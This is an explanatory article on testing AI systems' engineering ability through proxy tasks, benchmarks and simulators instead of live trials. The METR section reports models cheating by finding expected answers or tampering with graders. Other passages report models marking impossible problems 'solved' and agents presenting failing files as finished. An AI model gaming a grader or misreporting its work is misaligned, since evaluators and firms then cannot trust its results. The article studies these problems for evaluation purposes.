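# Evaluating AI systems on high-stakes engineering work without live trials

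## Why engineering ability is tested without live trials

Engineering firms, AI developers and regulators increasingly want to know whether an AI system could take on work such as designing a bridge, a chip or a laboratory procedure. Testing what a system can do, as distinct from what it tends to do, is called *capability evaluation*. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) also distinguish it from studies of the effects a system has once people are using it. The most direct test of engineering ability would be a *live trial*, in which the system does the actual job, with its real consequences, and somebody observes the result. Evaluators seldom run live trials. Instead, they use *proxy tasks*, which are cheaper or safer, and take the results as evidence about the real job.

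In one task from *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), AI systems must size the switchboards, overhead cable trays and 32 circuits of a building's low-voltage installation. Every cable has to stay within its ampacity (the current it can carry continuously without overheating) and within a limit on voltage drop (the loss of voltage along its length). The conclusive check of an AI system's schedules and drawings would be to install the cables and run the building at full load through several hot summers. A shorter trial could miss a cable that is one size too small. Such a cable may work well on the first day, but it runs warm and its insulation ages too fast, so the trouble shows up years later, possibly as a fire.

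### Four obstacles to a live trial

A live trial of that design costs as much as the installation, plus repairs if the design is bad. Robotics has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. They note that a software developer can often rerun tests with little effort after every edit, whereas a hardware trial uses robot time and may need someone to supervise it or put things right afterwards.

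The trial is also slow. Developers replace their AI models within months, so by the time the trial produced results on the wiring, after several summers, hardly anyone would still be using the system it tested.

Live trials can also endanger the people in the building. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, argue against waiting for reports of real accidents involving AI in the physical world, because such reports are scarce and the accidents do great harm to people. Retrying a failed action is harmless in most software, but it can be dangerous when a machine does it next to a person.

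Finally, many trials have effects that nobody can undo. Engineers can't return a poured foundation or a contaminated sample to its earlier state the way a programmer can restore a file. Where a reset is possible, someone has to engineer it. Li and colleagues point out that a reset that restores only the convenient starting states lets trials continue but removes the states in which the program most needs testing.

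### What a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator ran *n* live trials anyway and all of them succeeded. Call the true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, so it solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

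If an AI system designs ten buildings and none fails, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A hundred buildings without a failure lower that bound to 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. The statistician Hanley discussed it in a 1983 paper, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?", and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may otherwise assume a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient. Drug-safety specialists also use it when no trial patient has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After one failure in *n* trials, the 95% interval for the failure rate is roughly 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n*, according to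 *First time seeing a rare event* (2023). At 30,000 trials, the upper end therefore rises to 1.6 in 10,000, and the tester has to run about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to one in 10,000.

Some engineering has to meet far stricter standards than that. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units tested at once, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten units. The problem is less severe for road vehicles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality.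 *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* takes this figure from the research organisation RAND, and 3/*n* gives the same result. In RAND's 2016 report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence of safety. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of software reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

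Butler and Finelli allow an exception that bears on design work. If a system has to answer only once a month, and a tester can run it in a tenth of a second per answer, the same calculation gives about 16 days of testing. An AI system that designs buildings is somewhat similar, because a firm may need one design a month while a computer can produce thousands. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli observe that this often takes longer than running the program. For building designs, it is most of the work of testing. The results therefore depend heavily on the *grader*, meaning the program, simulator, person or other AI model that decides the score.

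### How human engineers earn trust

Clients don't ask a human engineer for 30,000 buildings without a failure, because they have plenty of information about the engineer and the proposed design before anything is built. The 3/*n* bound leaves out this kind of information because it uses only the trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback object to that in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They argue that anyone who already has relevant information should include it in the estimate as a prior probability, and that it is better to be candid than conservative.

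The checks in the power-distribution job are roughly as follows. The engineer calculates the load on each circuit, the current and the voltage drop, and compares the results with the limits in the electrical code. Software simulates how the installation behaves in a short circuit. Manufacturers have already tested the cables and breakers, and electricians test the insulation on site before they switch anything on. A second engineer reviews the package, and then a licensed professional signs it. Han and colleagues describe the codes as legally binding and say the sign-off exists because design errors are costly and can be catastrophic.

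Most of this carries over to an AI system because it concerns the design rather than the designer. A voltage-drop limit is the same whoever sized the cable, and a simulation is as informative as before, provided somebody has checked the simulator against measurements. Independent review carries over less well. Reviewers rarely redo every calculation. They check a sample, focusing on where people usually make mistakes, and assume that someone who got the difficult parts right will not have invented a cable size in an easy part. They would need separate evidence to assume the same of an AI system.

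Trust in an engineer's signature rests almost entirely on assumptions about people. Licensing bodies typically ask for a degree, some years of supervised practice and a pass in an examination, which can be short because the degree and the practice also provide evidence of ability. Engineers can lose their licence or be sued over a bad design, which gives them a reason to check again and sometimes to turn a job down. An AI system has no licence to lose, so a person or a company has to bear that liability. An engineer's track record is useful because the same person will be doing next year's work, whereas a new version of a model, or the same version with different tools, is in effect a new candidate. However, evaluators can put an AI system through the same job a hundred times in parallel, which nobody would ask of an engineer.

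An exam can badly mislead when the abilities behind it do not occur together as they do in people, as an example from robotics shows. Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025 on short written scenes drawn from hospital injury records, and asked which injury was most likely. The three strongest averaged 92.3%. The researchers then showed models pictures, stated a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest load it could lift, and asked them to point to objects it could handle safely. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the stated limits. The second task added images, pointing and the particulars of a machine, so the gap has no single cause. Still, anyone who had taken the first score as a measure of "physical safety" would have badly misjudged how models would do on the second task.

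*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The written scenes had little of it as a test of keeping a robot within its limits. Carro and colleagues warn that a common way to lose construct validity is to treat a number as if it were the quality it stood for, which leaves evaluators unable to ask whether the number was a good choice. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test's own conditions. A sound test might show that a system is good at sizing cables for American offices with tidy drawings, but the result might not hold for a hospital in another country whose drawings contradict one another.

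### False passes and false fails

A grader can accept work that would fail in reality (a *false pass*) or reject work that would succeed (a *false fail*). The counts below are invented. They describe 900 building designs and assume that the real outcome of each is known.

| | Would work in reality | Would fail in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accepts | 570 | 150 (false passes) | 720 |
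| Test rejects | 30 (false fails) | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 600 | 300 | 900 |

The system's pass rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. Only 600 of the designs are sound, though, and 150 of the 720 accepted designs, about one in five, would fail once built. The false-pass rate, the share of unsound designs that are accepted, is 150 out of 300, or 50%.

In practice an evaluator sees only the right-hand column of the table. If *q* is the pass rate, *a* is the share of sound designs that the test accepts, *b* is the share of unsound designs that it accepts (the false-pass rate) and *s* is the share of designs that are sound, then *q* = *as* + *b*(1 − *s*), so *s* = (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). Suppose the pass rate is 80% and the test accepts 95% of sound designs, as in the table. Then 83% of the designs are sound if the false-pass rate is 5%, but only 25% are if it is 75%. If the false-pass rate is 80%,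 a system would get the same pass rate without producing any sound designs. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that designs are sound until evaluators have measured *b*, which requires designs known to be bad. Evaluators can plant errors in good designs or collect old failures, but these may not resemble the mistakes that a new AI system makes.

Today's graders err in both directions. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of thirteen AI models that judged whether a robot had completed its task. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If that model misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, it would pass nearly a quarter of the failures. Li and colleagues also cite an analysis of one agent's failed attempts. In about a quarter of these, the instruction had left out or contradicted a condition for success, so some may have been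 caused by a flawed test rather than by the agent.

Repeated attempts make false passes more likely. If a grader accepts 5% of bad designs, a system that produces only bad designs has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted in twenty independent tries.

### Can, reliably, cannot

The kind of test an evaluator needs depends on the claim the test has to support, and people tend to confuse three such claims.

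The easiest claim to show is that a system *can* do a job, because one real success is enough. The danger is a false pass, where a failed run is scored as a success. The claim is also weak, since one success shows only that the system worked once.

Before handing over a building, a client wants to know that a system does the job *reliably*, so the 3/*n* arithmetic applies again. Repetition matters even on a single task. When Han and colleagues ran their strongest model three times on the same job, its best and worst scores differed by an average of 15 points out of 100. What the tester repeats also matters. Asking for a fresh design, running the same design again and moving to a new site each expose a different source of variation. Rerunning a fully deterministic simulation from the same starting point exposes none, so it adds nothing to *n*.

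A regulator might need to establish that a system *cannot* do a job, such as a dangerous laboratory procedure. False fails can make that conclusion wrong, and so can too little effort by the tester. *Elicitation*, the effort made to get a system's best performance through prompts, tools, time and training, can have a large effect on results. Li and colleagues describe a set of simulated robot tasks on which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded 28% of the time using only the robot's sensors. It succeeded 53% of the time when it could return to saved states without limit, and 77% with full access to the simulator. The last two figures overstate how well the model would work on physical hardware, which has no saved states. But a tester who had concluded from the 28% result that the model could not do the remaining tasks would have been wrong about many of them. Results also depend on the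 *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, files and repeated attempts. In Han and colleagues' tests, one model scored from 31% to 43% depending on the harness alone. A low score therefore supports a claim of inability only when combined with further argument.

Evaluators use several substitutes for live trials. They give AI systems exam questions and shortened versions of real jobs. They run designs through simulators, then build and test some of those that pass. In chip layout, for example, they compare quickly computed scores with the finished product. Experts grade drawings and calculations or estimate what a system could do. Evaluators also study people who work with AI, using controlled trials and workplace records.

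## Proxy tasks: exam questions, sub-tasks and shortened jobs

Evaluators who can't test an AI system on a whole job can test it on a smaller task. For the power-distribution job, they could ask it exam questions about voltage drop, have it size the cable for a single circuit, or give it a small workshop to wire instead of an office building. How well the result predicts performance on the real job depends on what the evaluators left out.

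### Exam questions

An exam score indicates how well a system will perform on the job if the system hasn't seen the questions before and if those who can answer them can usually also do the work. An evaluator has to check both conditions for an AI system.

American engineers usually take two exams on the way to a licence: the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam around graduation, and the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam after about four years of work. In *Can AI Chatbots Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE)*, Naser, Ross and colleagues (2023) gave two chatbots questions from the official practice exams. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 correctly answered 70.9% of 79 FE questions and 46.2% of 39 structural PE questions. Google's Bard scored 39.2% and 41%. The FE pass mark isn't published, but people generally put it at 60–70%, so ChatGPT-4 might have passed. However, the researchers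 left out many questions that depended on drawings, and neither chatbot correctly answered any of the FE questions on structural design.

In one of its mistakes, ChatGPT-4 correctly calculated the bending moment for a beam 4 inches wide and 12 inches deep, but used a moment of inertia of 6,912 in⁴ instead of 576. This gave a stress of 156 psi instead of 1,875 psi. The exam counts this as one wrong answer, but in a building the actual stress would be twelve times what the designer thinks it is.

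Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, looked at which part of an engineering question causes the difficulty. Their Level 1 questions need one formula, such as the energy a 200-watt drone uses in half an hour. Level 2 questions need several steps, for example to find out whether a battery will last for a 6 km flight that is partly uphill. The researchers also rewrote each of these questions in three ways and tested 16 models on all the versions. The average scores were:

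| | Original | Changed wording or numbers | Formulas supplied | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 82.9% | 81.5% | 85.5% | 89.4% |
| Level 2 | 66.6% | 61.6% | 68.6% | 79.2% |

The five-point drop at Level 2 suggests that some models had partly relied on questions they had seen in training. The evidence isn't clean, because the rewriting instructions also asked for the answer to be as difficult as possible. The last column, for the mathematical versions, shows that the models lost many of their points in setting up the calculation, which nobody will do for them in a real job. For example, one original question describes a platform 2 m wide that sinks 1 cm into water under a 60 kg load, and asks for its length. The mathematical version asks for 60/(2 × 0.01 × 1000), which leaves only a division because the writer has already done the physics.

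Level 3 consists of 43 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling contests, such as planning the pens of a sheep farm when the number of lambs is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues graded the answers against a *rubric*, a list of checkable criteria with points attached, which they based on the contests' marking schemes. The rubric covers four abilities: picking out the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, weighing competing goals and dealing with uncertainty. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 7.1 out of 10, while human answers, from prize-winning contest entries and strong students, scored 8.7. GPT-4.1 was also one of the two AI graders, but people reviewed the scores, and when people did all the grading themselves they gave it 7.2. Models that did well on the closed questions usually did well here too. Llama 4, however, did fairly well on the first two levels but came second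 to last on the third, partly because it left out the trade-offs that the rubric required.

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones leave few of the standard questions unsolved. In late September 2026, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 13 models 52 textbook-style mechanics problems. Eleven of the models solved at least 45, and four solved all of them: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The researchers also wrote 25 harder problems that combine effects textbooks treat separately, such as elastic and plastic bending. Two of the 14 models tested on these solved none, while GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. Solving all 25 is still compatible with a failure rate of 11%, by the same calculation as for buildings.

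High scores also require a correct answer key, because a wrong key marks good answers as failures. Yang and Wang cite an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, that revised almost half of its items. To avoid errors in their own key, they solved each problem with two independent methods and required the results to agree to one part in a million.

Exam questions nearly always have an answer, whereas an engineer at work may receive data that contradict each other. Yang and Wang made 30 problems impossible by changing one value or assumption in each. In one, a beam rests on ground that can push but can't pull, and the loads lift its left end by about 3.5 mm. The impossible version includes a gauge reading showing that this end has moved down. Models could report "solved" or "cannot solve" but were not warned that a problem might be flawed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the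 25 harder valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. An evaluator choosing between them by exam score would have picked Opus 4.8, even though it usually accepts impossible data.

### Sub-tasks

In a sub-task, the system does a piece of the actual work. The result carries over to the job if the step is equally hard there, with the same tools and equally messy inputs.

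Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PDAgent-Bench*, tested 11 models on the physical design of chips, the stage at which engineers turn a list of logic gates and connections into a layout that a factory can make. Their 353 tasks include 90 questions about concepts, 43 on reading reports and diagnosing problems, and 210 that ask for a script, the file of commands with which an engineer operates the design software. The other ten are complete layouts. Most of the scripts are for "place and route", which means positioning the gates and wiring them up. These are the scores of four models, with one attempt per task:

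| Model | Concept questions | Scripts for IC Compiler II | Scripts for Innovus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.4% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.4% | 45.5% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 72.6% | 34.0% | 25.6% |

GPT-5-mini scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on the concept questions (first column), yet GPT-5.5 wrote eight times as many correct scripts for one of the tools. The concept scores come from an AI grader, and three senior engineers who graded the same answers gave every model a lower score. They gave GPT-5-mini 70%, about the same as DeepSeek-Chat. Their grades make the concept questions look like a slightly better measure of knowledge, but no better at predicting how many correct scripts a model will write, because DeepSeek-Chat still wrote six times as many as GPT-5-mini for IC Compiler II.

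Li, Chen and colleagues report that in about 92% of the failed scripts, the model chose the right command but got its arguments wrong or left some out. At work, the model can look up the command and try again if the software stops with an error message, but if the software accepts a wrong value, the mistake ends up in the layout. Difficulty also varied with the tool. GPT-5.5 got 81.8% of the scripts right for a program that checks whether two versions of a circuit are logically equivalent.

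### From single steps to the whole job

Suppose a job has 20 steps, a system gets each step right 97% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the failures are independent, its chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. To complete 95% of such jobs correctly, the system would have to get 99.7% of the steps right. The difference between 97% and 99.7% is hard to detect in a test with a few dozen sub-tasks.

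Failures in real jobs are rarely independent, so the average score per step doesn't determine how many whole jobs succeed. Suppose each job has 20 steps and a system gets 3% of all steps wrong. If it misreads the drawings for some jobs and gets every step of those jobs wrong, but makes no mistakes in the others, 97% of the jobs succeed. If no job contains more than one mistake, the mistakes are spread over 60% of the jobs, and only 40% succeed. A more realistic case lies in between. If half the jobs are easy, with 99.5% of steps right, and half are difficult, with 94.5%, the average is still 97%, and about 61% of the jobs succeed (90% of the easy ones and 32% of the difficult ones). Evaluators therefore have to run at least some complete jobs to measure the success rate.

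Repeated runs of the same problem offer some indirect evidence about how errors cluster. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, solved 16 of Yang and Wang's 25 harder problems in all three runs and another eight in only one or two, so a second run might expose those errors. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 19 problems at least once and failed the other six in all three runs, so checking its answer against another run would be less likely to help.

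A system that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better than 54%. If it fixes two-thirds of them, the failure rate per step falls from 3% to 1%, and 82% of the 20-step jobs succeed. But if it also spoils 1% of the correct steps while checking them, only 67% of the jobs succeed.

Repair is an ordinary part of chip layout. Li, Chen and colleagues built an agent, a model that operates the design software and reads its reports, and had it lay out an encryption circuit. The layout had 303 violations of the manufacturing rules after routing and none after the optimisation step that follows. A test that stopped at routing would have recorded a failure. The researchers did not compare the layout with the circuit it was supposed to implement, which is one of the usual final checks, so even a layout without violations could be wrong.

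Noticing a flaw helps only if the system also acts on it in a way the next step can use. Three of the newer Anthropic models in Yang and Wang's test failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. According to the AI raters who read the replies, the model stated the flaw in all 12. In 11, it then answered a corrected problem but still reported the original as "solved". An engineer reading the reply would see the correction, but a program that reads only the status would pass the numbers on. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the accompanying text, not in the structured answer such a program would use.

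Combining solutions to sub-tasks can itself be difficult. In one robotics test, agents solved sub-problems separately but then failed to combine the solutions in a single robot.

### Shortened jobs

A shortened job keeps the steps together on a smaller scale. To extrapolate from it, an evaluator has to assume that difficulty increases with length in the same way for real jobs as for test tasks. That is doubtful for some engineering work. A cable schedule for 300 circuits takes much longer than one for 30, but most of it repeats the same calculation. A week's work on a foundation in unusual soil might be a single hard problem that has no short version.

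METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reports its results as a *time horizon*. Skilled people first do a range of tasks, mostly in software, so that METR knows how long each one takes a human. The model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

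Here *t* is the time a skilled human needs for the task, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *β* describes how steeply that chance falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The formula doesn't include the time the model takes.

A model with a horizon of eight hours can't necessarily be trusted with a day's work. If *β* is 0.7, a value chosen here for illustration, the model succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a human two hours, and reaches 99% only on tasks that take a human about five minutes or less.

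The method is least reliable for long horizons. Long tasks are scarce because creating them means paying skilled people for days of work. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the test, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. For example, if the longest tasks take 16 hours and the curve has a *β* of 0.5, a model that succeeds at 15 out of 20 of those tasks has a horizon of 73 hours, assuming the curve passes through that point. With 17 out of 20, the horizon is 177 hours, so two extra successes more than double the estimate.

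This makes the horizon very sensitive to cheating, where a model gets a task accepted without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the grader. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Every way of scoring such runs can bias the result. Counting them as successes gives credit for false passes. Counting them as failures is right if the claim is that the model does the work when asked, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Leaving them out avoids both problems only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the easy ones, and the horizon is overestimated. For an engineering firm, the share of runs with cheating is probably more useful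 than any of the three horizons, because the firm most wants to avoid accepting a design that nobody has really checked.

### What a pass or a failure proves

People often assume that a system that fails a proxy task can't do the real job, but that one that passes may still be unable to do it. Developers use the first assumption in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, when they report a model's failure at an easier task as evidence that it can't do the dangerous one.

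In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare assessing an AI system's abilities to the high jump. If an athlete can jump no higher than two metres, we know without testing that they will fail at three. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of all attempts is much less useful, because the bar may have been low. Most benchmark scores are like that percentage, since few benchmarks record how demanding each question is, or in what respect. Prunty and colleagues rate questions on 18 abilities, such as working memory, and ask employees how important each ability is for their work. They recommend using the resulting scores to choose which tasks to pilot, not to replace the pilot, partly because importance ratings don't show how much of each ability the job requires.

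Failing a test does not show that a system is unable to do the work if the test withholds something the system would have on the job. Without help, the chip-layout agent failed at early steps such as setting up the design. Li, Chen and colleagues then gave it a library of scripts and advice based on the experience of senior engineers, and it completed all three of the layouts they describe in detail, meeting the timing targets with no rule violations. A chip company would have such know-how in-house, so the failure without it is weak evidence of what the agent could do there. The later success was a result of the model and the library combined.

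Even the answer form can produce a false failure. When Yang and Wang retested Anthropic's Opus 5 with a form that offered "cannot solve", it rejected only 12 of the 30 impossible problems. With a form that offered "flawed" instead and asked for the type of defect, it rejected all 30. A tester who used only the first form would have concluded that the model couldn't recognise most impossible problems. The second form had a drawback for other models. Sonnet 5.5's correct answers on the 30 valid versions fell from 29 to 25.

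Passing a proxy task does show ability when the proxy is at least as demanding as the job in every respect that matters. Some proxies are also complete pieces of work. For example, if the job is to write scripts that check circuits for equivalence, and a system has written many that work on real circuits in the real tool, the main remaining uncertainties are how reliable the system is and whether future circuits will be similar.

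A proxy task's error rates determine whether a pass or a failure is better evidence. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that a system can or can't do the job. If 90% of capable systems and 30% of incapable ones pass the proxy, a pass raises the probability that the system is capable to 75% and a failure lowers it to 12.5%, so a failure is more informative. If the proxy is harder, and only 60% of capable systems and 5% of incapable ones pass, a pass raises the probability to 92% and a failure lowers it only to 30%, so a pass is more informative. An evaluator therefore needs a proxy that nearly every capable system would pass to rule out an ability, and one that hardly any incapable system would pass to establish it.

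## Designs graded by simulation

Most engineering briefs have more than one right answer, so an answer key is of little use. Two engineers may design different but sound trusses for the same roof. Evaluators can instead run each design through a simulator, a program that calculates how the object would behave, and grade the result. A simulation usually takes seconds to hours, so an AI system can also work as engineers do, by looking at the result, changing the design and trying again.

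### From the brief to the score

*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines this procedure formally and applies it to 47 engineering tasks. It represents each task as *τ* = (*C*, *x*₀, *E*). The context *C* contains the brief, the constraints and any reference data, which the AI system can read but not change. The initial solution *x*₀ is a design that works, though usually not very well. The evaluator *E* is the program that grades designs.

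In one task, the system has to charge a lithium-ion cell as quickly as possible. A large current would do this, but it heats the cell and raises the voltage, and a high voltage can damage the cell's materials. A large current can also cause lithium plating, where lithium builds up as metal on the negative electrode instead of moving into it. Plating reduces the cell's capacity and can eventually short-circuit it. The brief therefore limits voltage, temperature, plating and long-term degradation. These limits are *hard constraints*, meaning requirements that a design must meet whatever its other merits.

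The editable design is a charging profile, which consists of a series of constant currents and the charge levels at which the charger switches between them. The initial solution uses one current throughout. The evaluator runs the profile through a simplified model of the cell's chemistry, temperature and ageing, and returns two values. The first, *v*(*x*), is 1 if the design *x* meets every hard constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The second, *s*(*x*), is a score that combines charging time, degradation, peak temperature and voltage, and it counts only if *v*(*x*) is 1. The AI system sees both values, revises the profile and submits it again, until it has used up a budget of *B* attempts. Its result is the best score among the designs that met the constraints:

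*s*\* = max *s*(*x*ₜ), over all attempts *t* from 0 to *B* with *v*(*x*ₜ) = 1

Here is how a short run might go, with invented numbers:

| Attempt | Charging time | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial solution) | 60 minutes | met |
| 1 | 38 minutes | too much plating |
| 2 | 47 minutes | met |
| 3 | 43 minutes | too hot |
| 4 | 45 minutes | met |

If the score depended only on time, the result would be 45 minutes. Attempts 1 and 3 use up budget and can't win, but they help the system find the limits.

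The best score a system reaches within a budget shows what it can do, but not how reliably it does it. That score is useful to a company that simulates every design and keeps the best one, but it would mislead a company that wanted to use the system's first answer.

### Results on three benchmarks

EngDesign, a benchmark Guo and colleagues published in 2025, covers nine engineering domains. It checks whether a design works by running tests such as circuit simulations or finite-element analysis, which divides a part into small elements and calculates the stress and deformation in each. The best model at the time solved about a third of the tasks.

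Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure is out of date, but it's hard to tell by how much. In 2026, three of nine models tied for first place on EngDesign, a task in Frontier-Eng that combines seven problems. They may have reached the maximum score, but Chi and colleagues mainly report ranks, which don't show how much room for improvement is left.

The tasks in Frontier-Eng range from graphics-card programs and factory schedules to robot controllers, optical systems and trusses. Chi and colleagues gave each model 100 attempts per task and averaged its rank over all 47 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with an average rank of 3.54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63, and the fourth-placed model had 4.76. But GPT-5.4 had averaged 5.68 in its original run, which the researchers replaced with a complete rerun under the same protocol. Unless something went wrong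 in the original run, chance alone can shift a model's average rank by about two places, which is more than the gap between first and fourth, so the order of the leading models means little.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can operate the software that engineers use. Its 1,301 tasks involve 26 professional programs for jobs such as modelling parts and buildings, running simulations, preparing parts for machine tools and laying out circuits. The graders reopen the submitted files, measure the properties specified in the brief, such as dimensions or electrical connections, and pass any submission that meets all the requirements, without comparing it with a single reference design. In optimisation tasks, a design that meets every constraint gets a quality score between 0 and 1, and any other design gets 0.

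Gao and colleagues check their graders for false fails and false passes by testing them on reference solutions, other valid solutions and deliberately flawed submissions.

The researchers tested seven models on a sample of 306 tasks, and the strongest scored 44.7 out of 100. Only 3.6% of runs succeeded on tasks that required passing files between several programs. Every model did worse with a mouse and screenshots than with typed commands, so the scores partly measure skill with the software rather than engineering ability. The seven models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-6 Astra, so the newest systems may do better.

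In most failed runs, the agent either ran out of turns or declared the job finished and handed over files that failed the checks. An agent that runs out of turns might succeed if given more. Faulty files presented as finished are a bigger problem for an engineering firm, because somebody has to notice the fault.

### Parts that look right but don't work

An automatic grader can test the wrong property. Some benchmarks for computer-aided design (CAD) check only that the agent's file produces a solid object, or that the object roughly matches a reference shape. *CAD-bench* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, shows how much such checks miss. Its 17 tasks range from cubes and brackets to screws and gearboxes. For gearboxes, the evaluator simulates the parts as rigid bodies and checks whether they transmit the required motion.

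One of the gearboxes has to turn the motion through a right angle. Agents produced valid solid geometry in 97% of their 32 attempts at it, but their average score was 4%. On a benchmark that checked only whether the file builds, this task would have looked almost solved.

To test its own graders, *CAD-bench* uses parts with known defects. The table compares three kinds of check on some of them:

| Submission | Builds | Rough geometry | Full check |
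|---|---|---|---|
| Valid screw | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Screw without a socket for the key | 100% | 72% | 63% |
| Screw without a thread | 100% | 44% | 27% |
| Flange without bolt holes | 100% | 34% | 18% |
| Solid bar where the gears should be | 100% | – | 0% |

In a rough comparison of shapes, a screw without a thread gets nearly half marks because most of its volume is in the right place. The thread is a small part of the shape, but the screw can't hold anything without it. Similarly, a solid bar in place of gears fits between the axle holes and fills about the same space, but nothing turns.

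The full check has weaknesses too. A screw without a socket can't be tightened with a key but still scores 63%, so an average score isn't the share of parts that work. The check may also fail valid designs. Agents averaged 7% when asked to make a matching bolt and nut, although a bolt and nut with no threads score 41%, so many of the agents' attempts must have lost points for something other than bad threads. The paper acknowledges that a valid design could lack a feature that the grader looks for.

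Having an AI model judge pictures of the part might not help. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, a survey of AI systems that build and revise their own work, warn that such judges may add little independent evidence if they share the blind spots of the system that made the design.

The agents in these runs used models from spring 2026, so their scores are probably lower than those of current systems.

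### Coarse and detailed simulators

A simulator's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the real object. A rigid-body simulation, for example, treats parts as unable to bend or break, so it can show that gears turn but not that their teeth will survive the load. Higher fidelity usually takes more computing time, so designers often search with a faster, lower-fidelity model and check the result with a better one. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) used this approach for two parts.

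For the simpler part, the designer reshapes the hole in a square plate to lower the peak stress at its edge when two separate loads pull on the plate. The coarse model has 16 elements along a quarter of the hole, while the fine model that judges the designs has 96. The researchers first ran Tosca, an industrial program that improves a shape by moving points on its surface in small steps. These were the peak stresses in megapascals:

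| | Coarse model | Fine model |
|---|---|---|
| Round hole | 162.3 | 171.6 |
| Tosca's best shape | 95.5 | 109.4 |
| Reduction | 41% | 36% |

Most of the gain remained on the fine model. But the coarse model had understated the peak stress of Tosca's shape by 13%, compared with 5% for the round hole. Tosca had produced a sharp step in the edge, and the coarse elements were too large to show the stress there.

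The researchers also had AI agents work on the coarse model, which understated the stress in their designs by 4% to 10%. In seven of ten runs, the agent's design beat Tosca's on the fine model. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they knew their designs would be graded on a finer model, and one explicitly allowed for this. They were also limited to adding smooth bumps to the edge, which made a sharp step unlikely.

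Engineers often check whether a mesh is fine enough by refining it again. When Starostina and colleagues doubled the resolution of the fine model, the peak stress rose by another 1.8% for Tosca's shape and by at most 1.6% for the agents' best designs, so even finer elements would probably change it little.

Smaller elements only solve the same equations more accurately. A model can also gain fidelity by including more physics, as in the researchers' main case, a magnesium stent. A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A machine first crimps (squeezes) it onto a balloon, which later expands it inside the vessel. Most of the strain occurs in the bends of the stent's zigzag struts.

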